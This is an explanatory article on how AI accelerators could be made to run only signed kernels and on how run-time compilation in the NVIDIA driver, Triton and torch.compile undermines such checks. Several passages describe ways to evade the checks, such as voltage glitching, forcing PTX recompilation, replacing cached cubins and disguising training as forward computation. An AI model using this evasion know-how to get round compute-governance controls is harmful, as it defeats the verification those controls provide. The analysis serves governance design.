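# Signing GPU kernels that are compiled at run time: PTX, Triton and torch.compile

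## GPU kernels, digital signatures and why anyone would require them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs and similar chips are called AI accelerators, and they do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The small programs that run on them are called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel, which is the core of an operating system). For example, one kernel multiplies two matrices and another adds up a column of numbers. A training run consists largely of running such kernels repeatedly on new data.

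Some proposals for governing AI would let an accelerator run only code that an outside authority has approved and cryptographically signed. Code signing is an old idea in computer security, and most of the tools for it already exist. But a lot of machine-learning software generates and compiles its kernels while it runs, so nobody can sign them in advance.

### How a kernel reaches the chip

An accelerator takes commands from the host CPU, an ordinary processor in the same server. The host runs the main program, often written in Python with a library such as PyTorch, and controls the accelerator through a driver, which is software from the chip's maker. To run a kernel, the host loads the kernel's machine code and input data into the accelerator's memory, then adds a launch command to a queue. The command identifies the kernel, gives the memory addresses of the data and sets the number of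 parallel threads. The accelerator reads the queue and spreads the threads over its cores while the host continues to queue commands. A program may load a kernel once and launch it millions of times, so checking the kernel when it is loaded adds much less overhead than checking it at every launch.

Machine code is the only form of a program that the chip can execute, and people rarely write it by hand. A programmer writes source text, for instance in CUDA C++ (NVIDIA's extension of the C++ language) or in Triton (a Python-like language from OpenAI). A compiler turns the source into an intermediate representation, or IR, which is a form of the program somewhere between source text and machine code. On NVIDIA hardware the next form is usually PTX, a documented assembly-like language that stays the same across many GPU models. A last translation step produces the machine code for one particular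 GPU model. NVIDIA calls that code SASS and stores it in a file called a cubin. The chain in short:

source text → IR → PTX → machine code

The last step can happen on a developer's computer long before anyone uses the kernel, or on the server while a job is running.

### Hashes, signatures and allowlists

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

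A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever approved the file. The signer has a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to get the signature *s*. Someone who receives a file *m′* with *s* computes H(*m′*) and uses the public key to test whether *s* matches it. If *m′* differs from *m* by one byte, H(*m′*) is a different number and the test fails. The test ignores what the program does, so it fails whether the byte belonged to a crucial instruction or to a timestamp in the file's header. Two compilations of the same source can therefore produce kernels that behave identically but need separate signatures.

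An admission check decides whether a kernel may be loaded onto an accelerator. The obvious way to build one is to verify signatures, and the check can require more than one approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for such a check. The device hashes the file with SHA-256, then skips any signer who is not on its list of authorized keys or whom it has already counted. It verifies each remaining signature against that signer's public key and accepts the file once it has *k* valid signatures out of *n* possible signers. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, no two signers could get a file accepted on their own. Petrie and Aarne wrote the pseudocode for updates to firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's own components), but the logic doesn't depend on what the file contains, so it would work equally well for a kernel.

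The other common design is an allowlist, a list of the hashes of all permitted files. The device hashes each file it receives and checks whether the hash is on the list. The authority has to protect one list instead of signing every file, but it must send out a new list whenever somebody needs a new kernel. A list of forbidden hashes would be close to useless, since adding one do-nothing instruction to a banned kernel changes its hash.

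Neither design shows that the code is harmless. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. It also doesn't expire by itself, so a file with a known flaw still has a valid signature years later. Firmware designers handle this with rollback protection, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older files.

### Why governance writers want an admission check

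The governance case begins with mistrust between rivals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will hesitate to regulate their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same, and that current ways of providing this assurance would expose too many secrets. Accelerators are a natural place to look for it because frontier AI needs many of them and only a few companies can make them.

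The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal that started with the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Each accelerator would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. Its design would be open source so that suspicious parties could audit it. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and might also destroy the accelerator.

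In its mild version, the guarantee processor only produces signed statements for a verifier (the outside party that needs the assurance) about how the operator (whoever runs the accelerators) has used the chip. In its strict version, it enforces rules and blocks whatever breaks them. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the device could require a firmware update at intervals, say every three months, and stop the accelerator if none arrives.

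An admission check for kernels would fit the flexHEG design well. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant, which they call an interlock, that sits on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator, so every kernel would have to pass through it. They put more effort into other ways of verifying what a chip computes, so checking signed kernels is only one use of flexHEG hardware.

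None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering of computation, the category in which it places flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari adds that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable increase in cost is 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% where regulations demand it and 20% with high-level political support. Their design goals also include a minimal impact on developers' workflow, which is the goal that a strict rule about signed code makes hardest to meet.

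Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey a much wider field, from satellite images to whistleblowers. Four of their options amount to controlling what code or operations an accelerator will run:

| Option | What the accelerator would run | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | Only individual workloads that carry a verifier's valid signature | Medium | 2–5 years |
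| Software and firmware restrictions | Only approved functions, for example no training across more than 16 GPUs | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Allow-list operation stack | Only GPU-level code that an international authority has issued | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Disallow-list operation stack | Anything except banned operations | Low | 2–15 years |

In these ratings, "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably invent the missing technology in a year. The time estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic, describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and say they have low confidence in most of them. The order of the options is probably more useful than the numbers. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a verifier may find it hard to approve workloads without substantial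 access to the developer's algorithms, and that the restrictions could be very difficult to make robust on existing chips.

The low rating for the disallow list points to a limit of any scheme based on kernels. The operation that Scher and Thiergart would most like to ban is backpropagation, the training step that calculates how to adjust each of a model's weights. Mathematically, it looks much like everything else an accelerator does. The same matrix-multiplication kernel can be used to train a model or to answer a user's question with it, and a signature on the kernel doesn't show which is happening. Scher and Thiergart's allow list avoids this problem by certifying whole uses, and their example is inference (running a finished model) with the Llama 70B model on a particular type of NVIDIA server. Signing individual kernels ensures only that somebody has had the chance to review the code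 on the chip, but other rules can build on that.

### Protecting an operator and constraining one

Nearly all code signing today is done for someone who wants it. A company signs its software so that an intruder cannot insert other code, and the company can loosen the check or turn it off if it gets in the way.

In AI, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It is meant to help AI laboratories protect their most valuable models from theft by the world's most capable intelligence services. It would place the model weights in isolated zones where accelerators verify a signature on all code before running it. That code includes firmware and "operator binaries", where "operator" seems to mean a mathematical operation, as is usual in machine learning, rather than the company running the chips. A laboratory adopts the standard to guard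 its own property, although the draft looks very much like a governance proposal and one of its two lead authors also co-wrote the survey of verification mechanisms. The laboratory decides what to sign, and it can also decide what stays outside the zone. For example, the draft places research experiments run by AI models in another part of the network, away from the weights.

In governance, the operator is the party under suspicion, so both the signing key and the signature check have to be beyond its control, even though the machine is in its own building. An operator with the key could sign anything, and if the check were part of the driver on the host CPU, the operator could install a modified driver. The software could be moved into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or change through software, and the hardware could sign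 a statement of what it loaded. Petrie and Aarne observe that this makes false records harder to produce but does not stop a developer from running different software outside the TEE.

Physical possession of a device gives an attacker a serious advantage. Petrie and Aarne describe a well-known attack on devices that accept only signed firmware. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, which can make the check pass. Game consoles are perhaps the most familiar products that use signatures to restrict their owners, and in 2011 hobbyists got past the Xbox 360's protection in a similar way, with a timed pulse to the processor's reset line. A state would have far more resources than hobbyists. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working in secret to cheat on a treaty, or thousands working openly once a government has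 decided to break it.

The comparison favours the defender in one respect. An operator who wants to escape a limit on large training runs may have to defeat the mechanism on thousands or even millions of accelerators without anyone noticing, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one device. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a governance mechanism need not be unbreakable, as long as breaking it is not worthwhile for most actors.

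The two situations differ in who can remove the check, and an operator may well have requested a check that it cannot remove. Petrie and colleagues include a type of rule they call a binding commitment, which a chip's owner accepts voluntarily and then cannot lift for a set period. Once the owner accepts the rule, the owner is the constrained party, and the technical requirements are the same as if a treaty had imposed it.

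### A signature needs a finished file

All of these schemes require the file to exist before anyone needs to run it. An authority can then review the file, hash it and sign it, and the accelerator can later confirm that it has received the same bytes. Just-in-time compilation breaks that sequence because it produces machine code while the program that needs it is running. The software may generate a kernel to suit the size of the data it has just received or the model of GPU it is running on, and the kernel is meant to run within seconds. No authority has seen the new file's hash, so a strict admission check will reject the file, even if the programmer's source text has not changed in a year. The authority could let the operator sign such files on the spot, but then the check would no longer constrain the operator.

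The governance papers do not work through this problem. Scher and Thiergart do not mention it under either workload approval or the allow list. Under the allow list, the authority is supposed to issue "the specific GPU-level code" for each use, which seems to assume that each use has a single finished file. The SL5 draft's control on code authentication requires a signature before execution but makes no provision for kernels that are created in the middle of a job. Petrie and Aarne come closest, noting in an appendix that proprietary NVIDIA drivers convert CUDA kernels into machine instructions. They also recognize a related difficulty, that a developer cannot fully declare a workload in advance if its path depends on the data. However, their signature procedure is for firmware, which changes rarely and has a known author, and they do not extend it to kernels. Working answers come mostly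 from people in ordinary software security and compiler development, who were solving other problems.

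## How the NVIDIA driver and Triton compile kernels while a program runs

On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, more than one layer of software can produce machine code while a job runs. The lowest is the driver, which translates PTX when a program doesn't include machine code compatible with the chip. Compilers such as Triton sit above the driver. They start from source code and normally pass the driver a finished cubin. Tools such as PyTorch's torch.compile sit above those compilers and generate the Triton source. Each layer makes choices that its input doesn't specify, so how many of those choices a signature covers depends on which stage is signed.

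### How the driver translates PTX

Every NVIDIA GPU has a compute capability, a version number such as 8.6 or 9.0 that identifies its features. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, a GPU can load a cubin only if the cubin was compiled for the same major version and the same or a lower minor version. A cubin compiled for 8.6 therefore runs on 8.6 and 8.9 GPUs, but not on 8.0 or 9.0 GPUs.

PTX gets around this because it is an instruction set for a virtual processor. For example, the PTX instruction `add.f32` adds two 32-bit floating-point numbers, whatever binary code a particular GPU uses for addition. PTX compiled for compute capability 7.0 normally works on any GPU with compute capability 7.0 or higher, including models released after the programmer compiled it.

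The ptxas tool turns PTX into a cubin. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes it as more like a compiler than the assembler its name suggests. An assembler would just replace each written instruction with its binary code, but ptxas also makes choices such as which values to keep in the chip's registers (its fastest storage) and which to move to slower memory.

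*WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which describes a system that defends CUDA kernels against memory-corruption attacks, illustrates why this matters to a reviewer. When the source code calls a helper function, the compiler may remove the call by copying the helper's body into the caller. It may also keep the call and store the return address either in a register or in memory, where a buffer overflow could overwrite it and redirect the program. Only the machine code shows which of these happened. In 86 of the 125 cases that Santos-Grueiro classified, the compiled code had no vulnerable return or indirect jump.

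Developers usually ship GPU code in a container called a fatbin, which can hold several cubins as well as PTX. NVIDIA's example has cubins for 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, plus PTX for 7.0. An 8.9 GPU can use the 8.6 cubin. On a 9.0 GPU none of the three fits, and the driver falls back on the PTX:

1. It looks in its compute cache, a directory on disk, for machine code that it made from this PTX on an earlier run.
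2. If the cache has none, it compiles the PTX with a compiler built into the driver.
3. It saves the result in the cache for next time.
4. It loads the machine code onto the GPU.

By default, the driver loads a kernel when the program first requests it, so a rarely used kernel might not be compiled until hours into a job.

The driver compiles PTX at run time so that old programs can run on new chips. NVIDIA gives the example of an application built for its Turing GPUs in 2018, which can run on a Blackwell GPU from 2025 without being rebuilt. The driver also discards its cached machine code whenever it is upgraded, so that old programs benefit from the new driver's compiler improvements. As a result, a program whose files haven't changed in years can run different machine code after a routine driver update.

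NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables* lists the settings that control this process:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT=1` | The driver ignores every cubin in the program and compiles the PTX instead |
| `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1` | The driver uses only the cubins, and a kernel without a compatible one fails to load |
| `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE=1` | The driver keeps no compiled code on disk and compiles the PTX again on every run |
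| `CUDA_CACHE_PATH` | Location of the cache; on Linux the default is `~/.nv/ComputeCache` |
| `CUDA_CACHE_MAXSIZE` | Size limit of the cache: 1 GiB by default on desktops and servers, 4 GiB at most |

NVIDIA lets developers disable PTX compilation to test whether they have built a cubin, a file of finished machine code, for every kernel. The setting stops any kernel that lacks one. It isn't a strict admission check, because whoever starts the program can change the setting and the driver doesn't check who produced the cubin.

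### Compiling from text in memory

A program can also avoid the driver's PTX compiler by including its own. NVRTC, documented in NVIDIA's *nvrtc*, is a library that compiles CUDA C++ from a string in memory. Before NVRTC existed, a program had to start nvcc, the ordinary CUDA compiler, as a separate process to compile a kernel at run time.

*Minimal NVRTC CUBIN generation example*, by msaroufim, shows the whole sequence with a kernel that adds two vectors. The program passes the kernel's source text to NVRTC with the name of a target GPU. NVRTC writes a cubin into ordinary memory, and the program gives the driver its address. The driver then loads the kernel and runs it. The cubin is never saved to disk, so a disk scanner would not find it. The source text in this example is fixed, but a program could just as easily insert an array length it had learned a millisecond earlier.

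According to NVIDIA's reference for the Python version of NVRTC, the compiler produces a cubin if the caller targets an actual GPU architecture and PTX if the target is a virtual one. CuPy, a Python library for array calculations, compiles its kernels to cubins by default, but one setting makes it produce PTX and leave the last compilation step to the driver, according to CuPy's *Environment variables*.

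For programs that already have PTX, NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes a library that does only the last step, compiling PTX to machine code. When the driver compiles PTX, it also loads the result in the same operation, and the program can't control how the driver caches it. With the library, the program passes in PTX and the name of a GPU and gets back the machine code as a block of bytes, which it can store anywhere and load later or not at all. NVIDIA's reasons for separating compiling from loading are early compilation and custom caching, but a signing scheme also needs this separation because it makes the finished machine code available before the GPU runs it.

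The same PTX can compile to different machine code depending on the options the caller sets through the API, such as the optimization level and the maximum number of registers per thread. The option `--fmad`, which is on by default, lets the compiler merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. The merged instruction rounds once instead of twice, so turning the option off can slightly change the numerical results.

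The compiler's version also matters, because two servers with identical copies of an application can have different PTX compilers in their drivers. The PTX Compiler API comes with the CUDA Toolkit, NVIDIA's package for developers, but the driver has its own compiler. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* notes that the toolkit no longer includes the driver, on Windows since version 13.1 and on Linux since 13.4. Existing CUDA 13 applications work with any driver from version 580 onwards, and the current branch is 615.

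### From a Python function to machine code in Triton

Triton lets a programmer write a kernel as a Python function that operates on whole blocks of data, and leaves it to the compiler to divide each block among threads. A kernel that adds two vectors takes a few lines:

```python
@triton.jit
def add_kernel(x, y, out, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    inside = i < n
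    total = tl.load(x + i, mask=inside) + tl.load(y + i, mask=inside)
    tl.store(out + i, total, mask=inside)
```

The first line marks the function for Triton's compiler, so Python never executes the body in the normal way. PyTorch followed a slightly longer version of this kernel through every stage of compilation, on a V100 GPU (compute capability 7.0), with vectors of 98,432 numbers and a block size of 1,024. The GPU runs 97 instances of the kernel, one per block. The last block has only 128 numbers, and the comparison `i < n` stops the kernel from reading or writing past the end of the vectors.

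Triton first translates the Python function into **Triton IR**. At this stage, one load operation still covers all 1,024 elements of a block, and nothing refers to threads or a GPU model. The IR already contains the data type and the block size of 1,024. PyTorch's listing also includes the Python file's path and line numbers, so compiling the same function from different folders produces IR files with different hashes.

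**Triton GPU IR.** Triton next divides the block among the GPU's threads. The listing now specifies the target, compute capability 7.0, and assigns four warps to each block. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute together. Each thread handles four adjacent numbers at a time, so the four warps cover 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 numbers in one pass and need two passes for the block. In a matrix multiplication, this stage would also arrange the data for the GPU's fast shared memory and for its tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices. This stage probably determines most of a Triton kernel's speed on a given chip.

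**LLVM IR** is the intermediate representation used by LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework. In this form, the code describes the work of a single thread instead of a whole block. The thread reads numbers from memory in groups of four, unpacks them and adds them in pairs. The reads and writes are snippets of NVIDIA assembly embedded in otherwise general code, so this LLVM IR would not work on another maker's GPU.

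**PTX.** LLVM then generates PTX, in which each thread's additions are `add.f32` instructions on numbered registers. PTX is written for a virtual processor, so these registers are virtual too, and the compiler can use as many as it needs.

Finally, Triton runs ptxas, which assigns the real registers and produces the cubin, a file of machine code for the server's GPU. Triton gives the driver the cubin, so the driver doesn't need to compile the PTX itself.

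### One function, many kernels

Triton compiles a function when the program first calls it, because information about the arguments isn't available until then. Using that information to produce a faster kernel is called specialization. The vector-addition kernel has three kinds of specialization.

A change in data type is the simplest reason for Triton to compile another kernel. The example adds 32-bit numbers, so if the program later calls the same function with 16-bit numbers, Triton compiles a second one.

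Alignment concerns where the data begins in memory. In the listing, Triton has marked the three vectors' addresses and the length *n* as multiples of 16. A thread can fetch four 32-bit numbers in one instruction if their address is a multiple of 16 bytes, so the LLVM IR reads them in groups of four. A vector that starts one element into an existing array would begin 4 bytes past a multiple of 16, and Triton would compile a version that doesn't assume alignment for that vector. Likewise, a vector of 98,448 numbers can reuse the original kernel because 98,448 is also a multiple of 16, but one of 98,433 numbers needs another kernel.

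Constants are arguments the programmer marks with `tl.constexpr`, here the block size. Triton writes the value 1,024 into the code, so changing the block size to 512 requires Triton to compile the kernel again. Programmers often have Triton try several block sizes and keep the fastest (autotuning), which further multiplies the number of kernels.

To sign every cubin this function could produce, an authority would have to consider every combination of data type, alignments and block size for every GPU model and compiler version. The function is about as simple as a useful kernel gets. In practice, a program uses only a few of these combinations, but which ones it uses depends on the data it receives.

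### What Triton leaves in its cache

Triton saves its results on disk so that the next run can skip the compilation. To find them again it computes a key, which the software company Red Hat sets out in Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025). In simplified form:

key = SHA-256(Triton ‖ source ‖ GPU ‖ options ‖ environment)

Here ‖ means joining pieces of text end to end. The five inputs are:

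- **Triton:** the version number and hashes of the compiler's core files.
- **Source:** the function's name and full content, the types of its arguments, its constants, and attributes such as alignment.
- **GPU:** the hardware platform and architecture, including the number of threads in a warp.
- **Options:** compiler settings such as the number of warps.
- **Environment:** any environment variables on a list of those that affect the result.

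If any of these changes, the key changes and Triton compiles again. The key, in a shorter text encoding, becomes the name of a directory in `~/.triton/cache/`. After PyTorch's run on the V100, that directory would contain these files:

| File | Contents | Where it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| `add_kernel.ttir` | Triton IR | In principle, any GPU that Triton supports |
| `add_kernel.ttgir` | Triton GPU IR | The target architecture, here 7.0 |
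| `add_kernel.llir` | LLVM IR | NVIDIA GPUs only, with a thread layout made for the target |
| `add_kernel.ptx` | PTX | NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 7.0 or higher |
| `add_kernel.cubin` | Machine code | GPUs of compute capability 7.0 and 7.5 |
| `add_kernel.json` | Compilation settings | Belongs with this build |

Triton does not use the portability shown in the last column. The GPU is one of the inputs to the key, so a server whose GPU has a different architecture computes a different key, finds no directory with that name, and compiles the kernel again from the Python function.

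PTX is also less portable than the table suggests. A compiler can restrict PTX to one architecture by adding the letter *a* to the target's name, so PTX for `sm_90a` compiles only for `sm_90a`. The letter *f* restricts it to a family of GPUs. The fastest matrix kernels, which matter most in AI, depend on the special matrix instructions of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. Code needs the *a* target to use those instructions, so the PTX for these kernels can't be compiled for other architectures.

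Triton's cache key is a hash of the compiler's inputs, not of the cubin the compiler produces, so it protects much less than the hashes in an allowlist. If someone replaced `add_kernel.cubin` with another file, the key would stay the same, and Triton would load the replacement whenever the key matched. Red Hat recommends sharing a cache directory among the members of a team, which is safe only if the team has another way to check that the files are genuine, such as the signatures Red Hat has since added to packaged caches.

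Triton also has official ways to change the result. With `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1`, it looks for a replacement file before it computes the key. The replacement can be an intermediate representation or PTX, and Triton continues compiling from there. Developers use this to tune kernels by hand. Triton can therefore already start partway through its compilation chain, as it would have to if an authority had signed the Triton IR instead of the Python.

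PyTorch's *Triton Plugin Extensions* describes a feature of Triton 3.7, released in 2026, that loads extra compiler code, called plugins, from files named in the environment variable `TRITON_PLUGIN_PATHS`. A plugin can insert, replace or disable individual steps at any stage, or take over the whole chain, on both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. A program can turn a plugin on for some kernels and off for others. Each plugin supplies its own part of the cache key, so a badly written one could make Triton reuse a kernel that it should have recompiled. People want plugins because they can make kernels faster. In PyTorch's test on an H100, a plugin from Meta helped cut one computation from 19.2 to 12.0 milliseconds. Meta previously had to maintain its own copy of Triton to offer this.

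On AMD GPUs, Triton follows the same steps up to LLVM IR. LLVM then produces AMD assembly, in a file ending in `.amdgcn`, and from it the machine code, in a file ending in `.hsaco`. These steps include no portable layer comparable to PTX. The whole compiler is open source, whereas people outside NVIDIA have to trust ptxas without being able to inspect its source.

### CUDA Tile IR

NVIDIA has begun to offer Tile IR, an alternative to PTX for programs that work on blocks of data, called tiles. The *Introduction* to NVIDIA's Tile IR specification presents it as a second virtual instruction set. PTX describes what each thread does, while Tile IR describes operations on whole tiles and leaves NVIDIA's compiler to handle the threads, the memory hierarchy and the tensor cores.

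Tile IR, like PTX, can be compiled either by the driver or by tileiras, a tool in the CUDA Toolkit. In a small example in NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR* documentation, a developer converts a Tile IR program into bytecode (a compact binary file) and can then either run tileiras to get a cubin for a specified GPU or give the bytecode directly to the driver, which compiles it at run time. *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) shows that a fatbin can also contain the bytecode.

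Triton can produce Tile IR through an additional backend (the part of a compiler that generates code for a particular target). NVIDIA announced this backend in January 2026 in *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*. At that time, users had to build it themselves and needed a Blackwell GPU. Some Triton operations did not work yet, and kernels that compute a separate memory address for every element, like the vector addition above, ran slowly.

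Tile IR has quickly gained support for more GPUs since then. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for each version, 13.2 added the older Ampere and Ada GPUs in March, 13.3 added Hopper in May, and 13.4, dated 26 October, supports the new Rubin GPUs in a preview. The Triton backend is now available prebuilt but is still optional. Under the instructions for TileGym, NVIDIA's collection of tile kernels, users install the backend in a separate directory from ordinary Triton and switch it on with `ENABLE_TILE=1`.

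Tile IR moves more of the compilation into NVIDIA's own tools for the kernels that use it. Normally, Triton's open-source code distributes each block over warps and chooses the data layout, and NVIDIA's closed compiler takes over only at PTX. With the new backend, Triton hands over the program while it still consists of operations on tiles. NVIDIA has published the definition of Tile IR and tools for reading and writing it, but the compiler comes as a finished program, tileiras, in the toolkit and as a second copy inside the driver. Reviewers can now read Triton GPU IR to find out how a block maps onto threads, but they would have no equivalent for kernels compiled through Tile IR.

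Reviewers benefit as well, because a program written in terms of tiles is shorter and closer to the mathematics than PTX. According to NVIDIA's *Binary Format*, the bytecode format is stable and newer drivers can read older bytecode, so a signed file could stay in use for years. But a correct file that was approved and never altered could still produce a faulty kernel. The notes for version 13.4 include a known bug in which certain loops fail to compile or give wrong results. The fault would then be in machine code that no one had reviewed.

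NVIDIA says that the new backend leaves a file ending in `.tileIR` in the Triton cache, where the ordinary backend leaves a `.cubin`, but does not say whether the new file holds bytecode or machine code. This matters for signing because bytecode would still have to be compiled.

### Where a signature could go

An authority could sign a kernel in any of the forms that it passes through. The later the form, the less can change afterwards:

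| Signed form | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Python function | Data types, alignment and constants; Triton's version, options and plugins; everything in the rows below |
| Triton IR | Division of the work among threads, use of memory, changes by plugins; everything in the rows for PTX and the cubin |
| Tile IR bytecode | Division of the work among threads, use of memory and tensor cores, version of NVIDIA's compiler; everything in the row for the cubin |
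| PTX | Registers, calls and merged instructions; compiler options; version of ptxas or the driver; everything in the row for the cubin |
| Cubin | Adaptation by the driver to a related GPU; changes by other software after loading |

The last row may be surprising, since a cubin is supposed to be finished machine code. Up to compute capability 9.x, a cubin that is compatible with a related GPU runs on it without further compilation. From 10.0 onwards, the generation that includes NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPUs, the driver can adapt a cubin when loading it on a different GPU of the same family. NVIDIA calls this off-target finalization. It takes much less work than compiling PTX, and by default the driver delays it until the program launches the kernel. The bytes that reach the chip may then differ from those the authority signed. This doesn't happen when the GPU is the exact model the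 cubin was compiled for, so an authority could avoid the problem by signing a separate cubin for each model.

Other software on the host can also alter a kernel. The main version of Santos-Grueiro's defence does this by inserting checks into machine code that a program has already loaded. An operator with the same access could insert other code. An operator could also leave a signed cubin untouched and set `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT=1`, and the driver would ignore the cubin and compile any PTX in the same program instead.

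These changes all happen on the host, so it matters where the admission check runs. If the driver checks the cubin's signature when the program passes it to the driver, the bytes can still change after the check passes. A check inside the accelerator's enclosure, such as the interlock that Petrie and Aarne describe, would examine the bytes as they arrive and catch all such changes, but it would also reject a cubin that the driver had adapted for good reasons.

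## How torch.compile, XLA and autotuning choose kernels at run time

A programmer wrote the vector-addition kernel in the last section, so an authority could have read its source before anyone ran it. Programs that use torch.compile also run many kernels that no person wrote. PyTorch generates their Triton source during the job, from the operations in the user's Python code and the sizes of the program's input arrays. XLA, a compiler that began at Google, does the same for JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. Both may also produce several versions of a kernel and time them on the chip to find the fastest.

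### How Dynamo captures a program

PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, executing each operation on a tensor (an array of numbers) as soon as Python reaches it. Most eager operations use kernels that ship precompiled with PyTorch or NVIDIA's libraries, so an authority could sign those kernels in advance.

Writing `@torch.compile` above a function sends it through a chain of compilers instead, starting with Dynamo. *Dynamo Overview* (Ansel and You, 2025) explains that Dynamo uses a hook in the standard Python interpreter to intercept the function's bytecode, the compact instructions that the interpreter executes. Just before the bytecode runs, Dynamo collects its tensor operations into a list called an FX graph, then replaces the bytecode with a version that calls the compiled graph. Anything that doesn't belong in the graph, such as adding an item to a Python list, stays in ordinary Python.

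The graph is valid only under the conditions in which Dynamo captured it, so Dynamo also records those conditions as guards. For each tensor, the guards cover its data type, device, the size of each dimension, memory layout and whether it requires gradients. On every later call, PyTorch checks the versions it has already compiled and runs one whose guards all pass. If no version qualifies, it captures and compiles the function again.

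Guards are the conditions PyTorch checks on each call before it reuses a compiled graph. They are meant to keep results correct and offer no security. *Trident* (2026), a paper on running Triton kernels from PyTorch, points out that a programmer can install a filter that drops some kinds of guard. PyTorch then has less to check, but it may reuse a graph when it shouldn't.

Some code can't go into a graph. PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) gives as examples many built-in Python functions, functions written in C, and if-statements whose outcome depends on the data. When Dynamo reaches such code, it makes a graph break. It compiles the operations it has collected so far, lets Python run the unsupported code, and then starts a new graph.

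Ansel and You's example function does a calculation on one tensor, reverses the sign of a second tensor if its sum is negative, and multiplies the two. Dynamo can't work out the sign of the sum in advance, so it splits the function into three pieces: the code up to the test, the continuation for a negative sum, and the continuation for any other sum. Dynamo captures each continuation only when the program first reaches it. If the sum is almost always positive, PyTorch may not compile the negative branch until days into a job. An authority that signed every kernel it saw in a trial run could therefore miss some.

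This kind of branching is common in large language models. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their sub-networks. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) reports that this routing causes graph breaks, because the choice of sub-network depends on values held on the GPU. An authority would probably prefer programs without breaks, since each would give it one complete graph to review. But in the paper's test, the prediction that a configuration with no breaks would be the fastest was wrong by a factor of three.

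### How AOTAutograd and Inductor generate kernels

A model's author normally writes only the forward pass, which calculates the output. Training also needs a backward pass, which carries out backpropagation. AOTAutograd, the second compiler in the chain, derives the backward pass. It traces both passes as one joint graph and then splits that graph in two, and PyTorch compiles both halves. According to the PyTorch team's slides at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, AOTAutograd also handles complications such as two tensors that share memory, so that later compilers don't have to.

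The "AOT" in AOTAutograd stands for "ahead of time", which is confusing because it derives the backward pass while the program is running, though before the program needs it.

A reviewer who reads the author's Python won't find the backward kernels, because nothing in the source corresponds to them directly. But AOTAutograd treats the backward pass as a separate graph, so training is fairly easy to recognize at this stage. Scher and Thiergart could not recognize it from individual operations. A determined operator could still hide training by writing out the backward pass by hand and presenting it as an ordinary forward calculation.

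Inductor, the last compiler before Triton, turns each graph into kernels. Its most important optimization is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. PyTorch's *Getting Started* (2025) shows this with a function that takes the cosine of 10,000 numbers and then the sine of the results. In eager mode, one kernel reads the input and writes the cosines to memory, and a second reads the cosines and writes the sines. With 32-bit numbers, those four transfers move 160,000 bytes. Inductor generates a single Triton kernel that keeps the cosines in registers, so it only has to read the input and write the sines, which moves 80,000 bytes.

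The generated Triton source sets the number of elements with the line `xnumel = 10000` and includes a note that both memory addresses and the length are multiples of 16. For 10,001 numbers, Inductor would write `10001` instead and leave the length out of the note. The source would then have a different hash, whereas the hand-written kernel in the last section kept the same source for every length. According to PyTorch, the generated code may also differ between hardware.

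When several GPUs share the work on each tensor, PyTorch may write each GPU's coordinates in the cluster into its graph as constants, so that every GPU gets a different graph. PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) describes a setting that replaces the constants with variables, so that all the GPUs can use the same graph.

### Recompilation and dynamic shapes

A very small function is enough to make a guard fail:

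```python
@torch.compile
def add_one(x):
    return x + 1

add_one(torch.ones(3, 3))  # compiles a version for 3 × 3
add_one(torch.ones(4, 4))  # the size guard fails; compiles again
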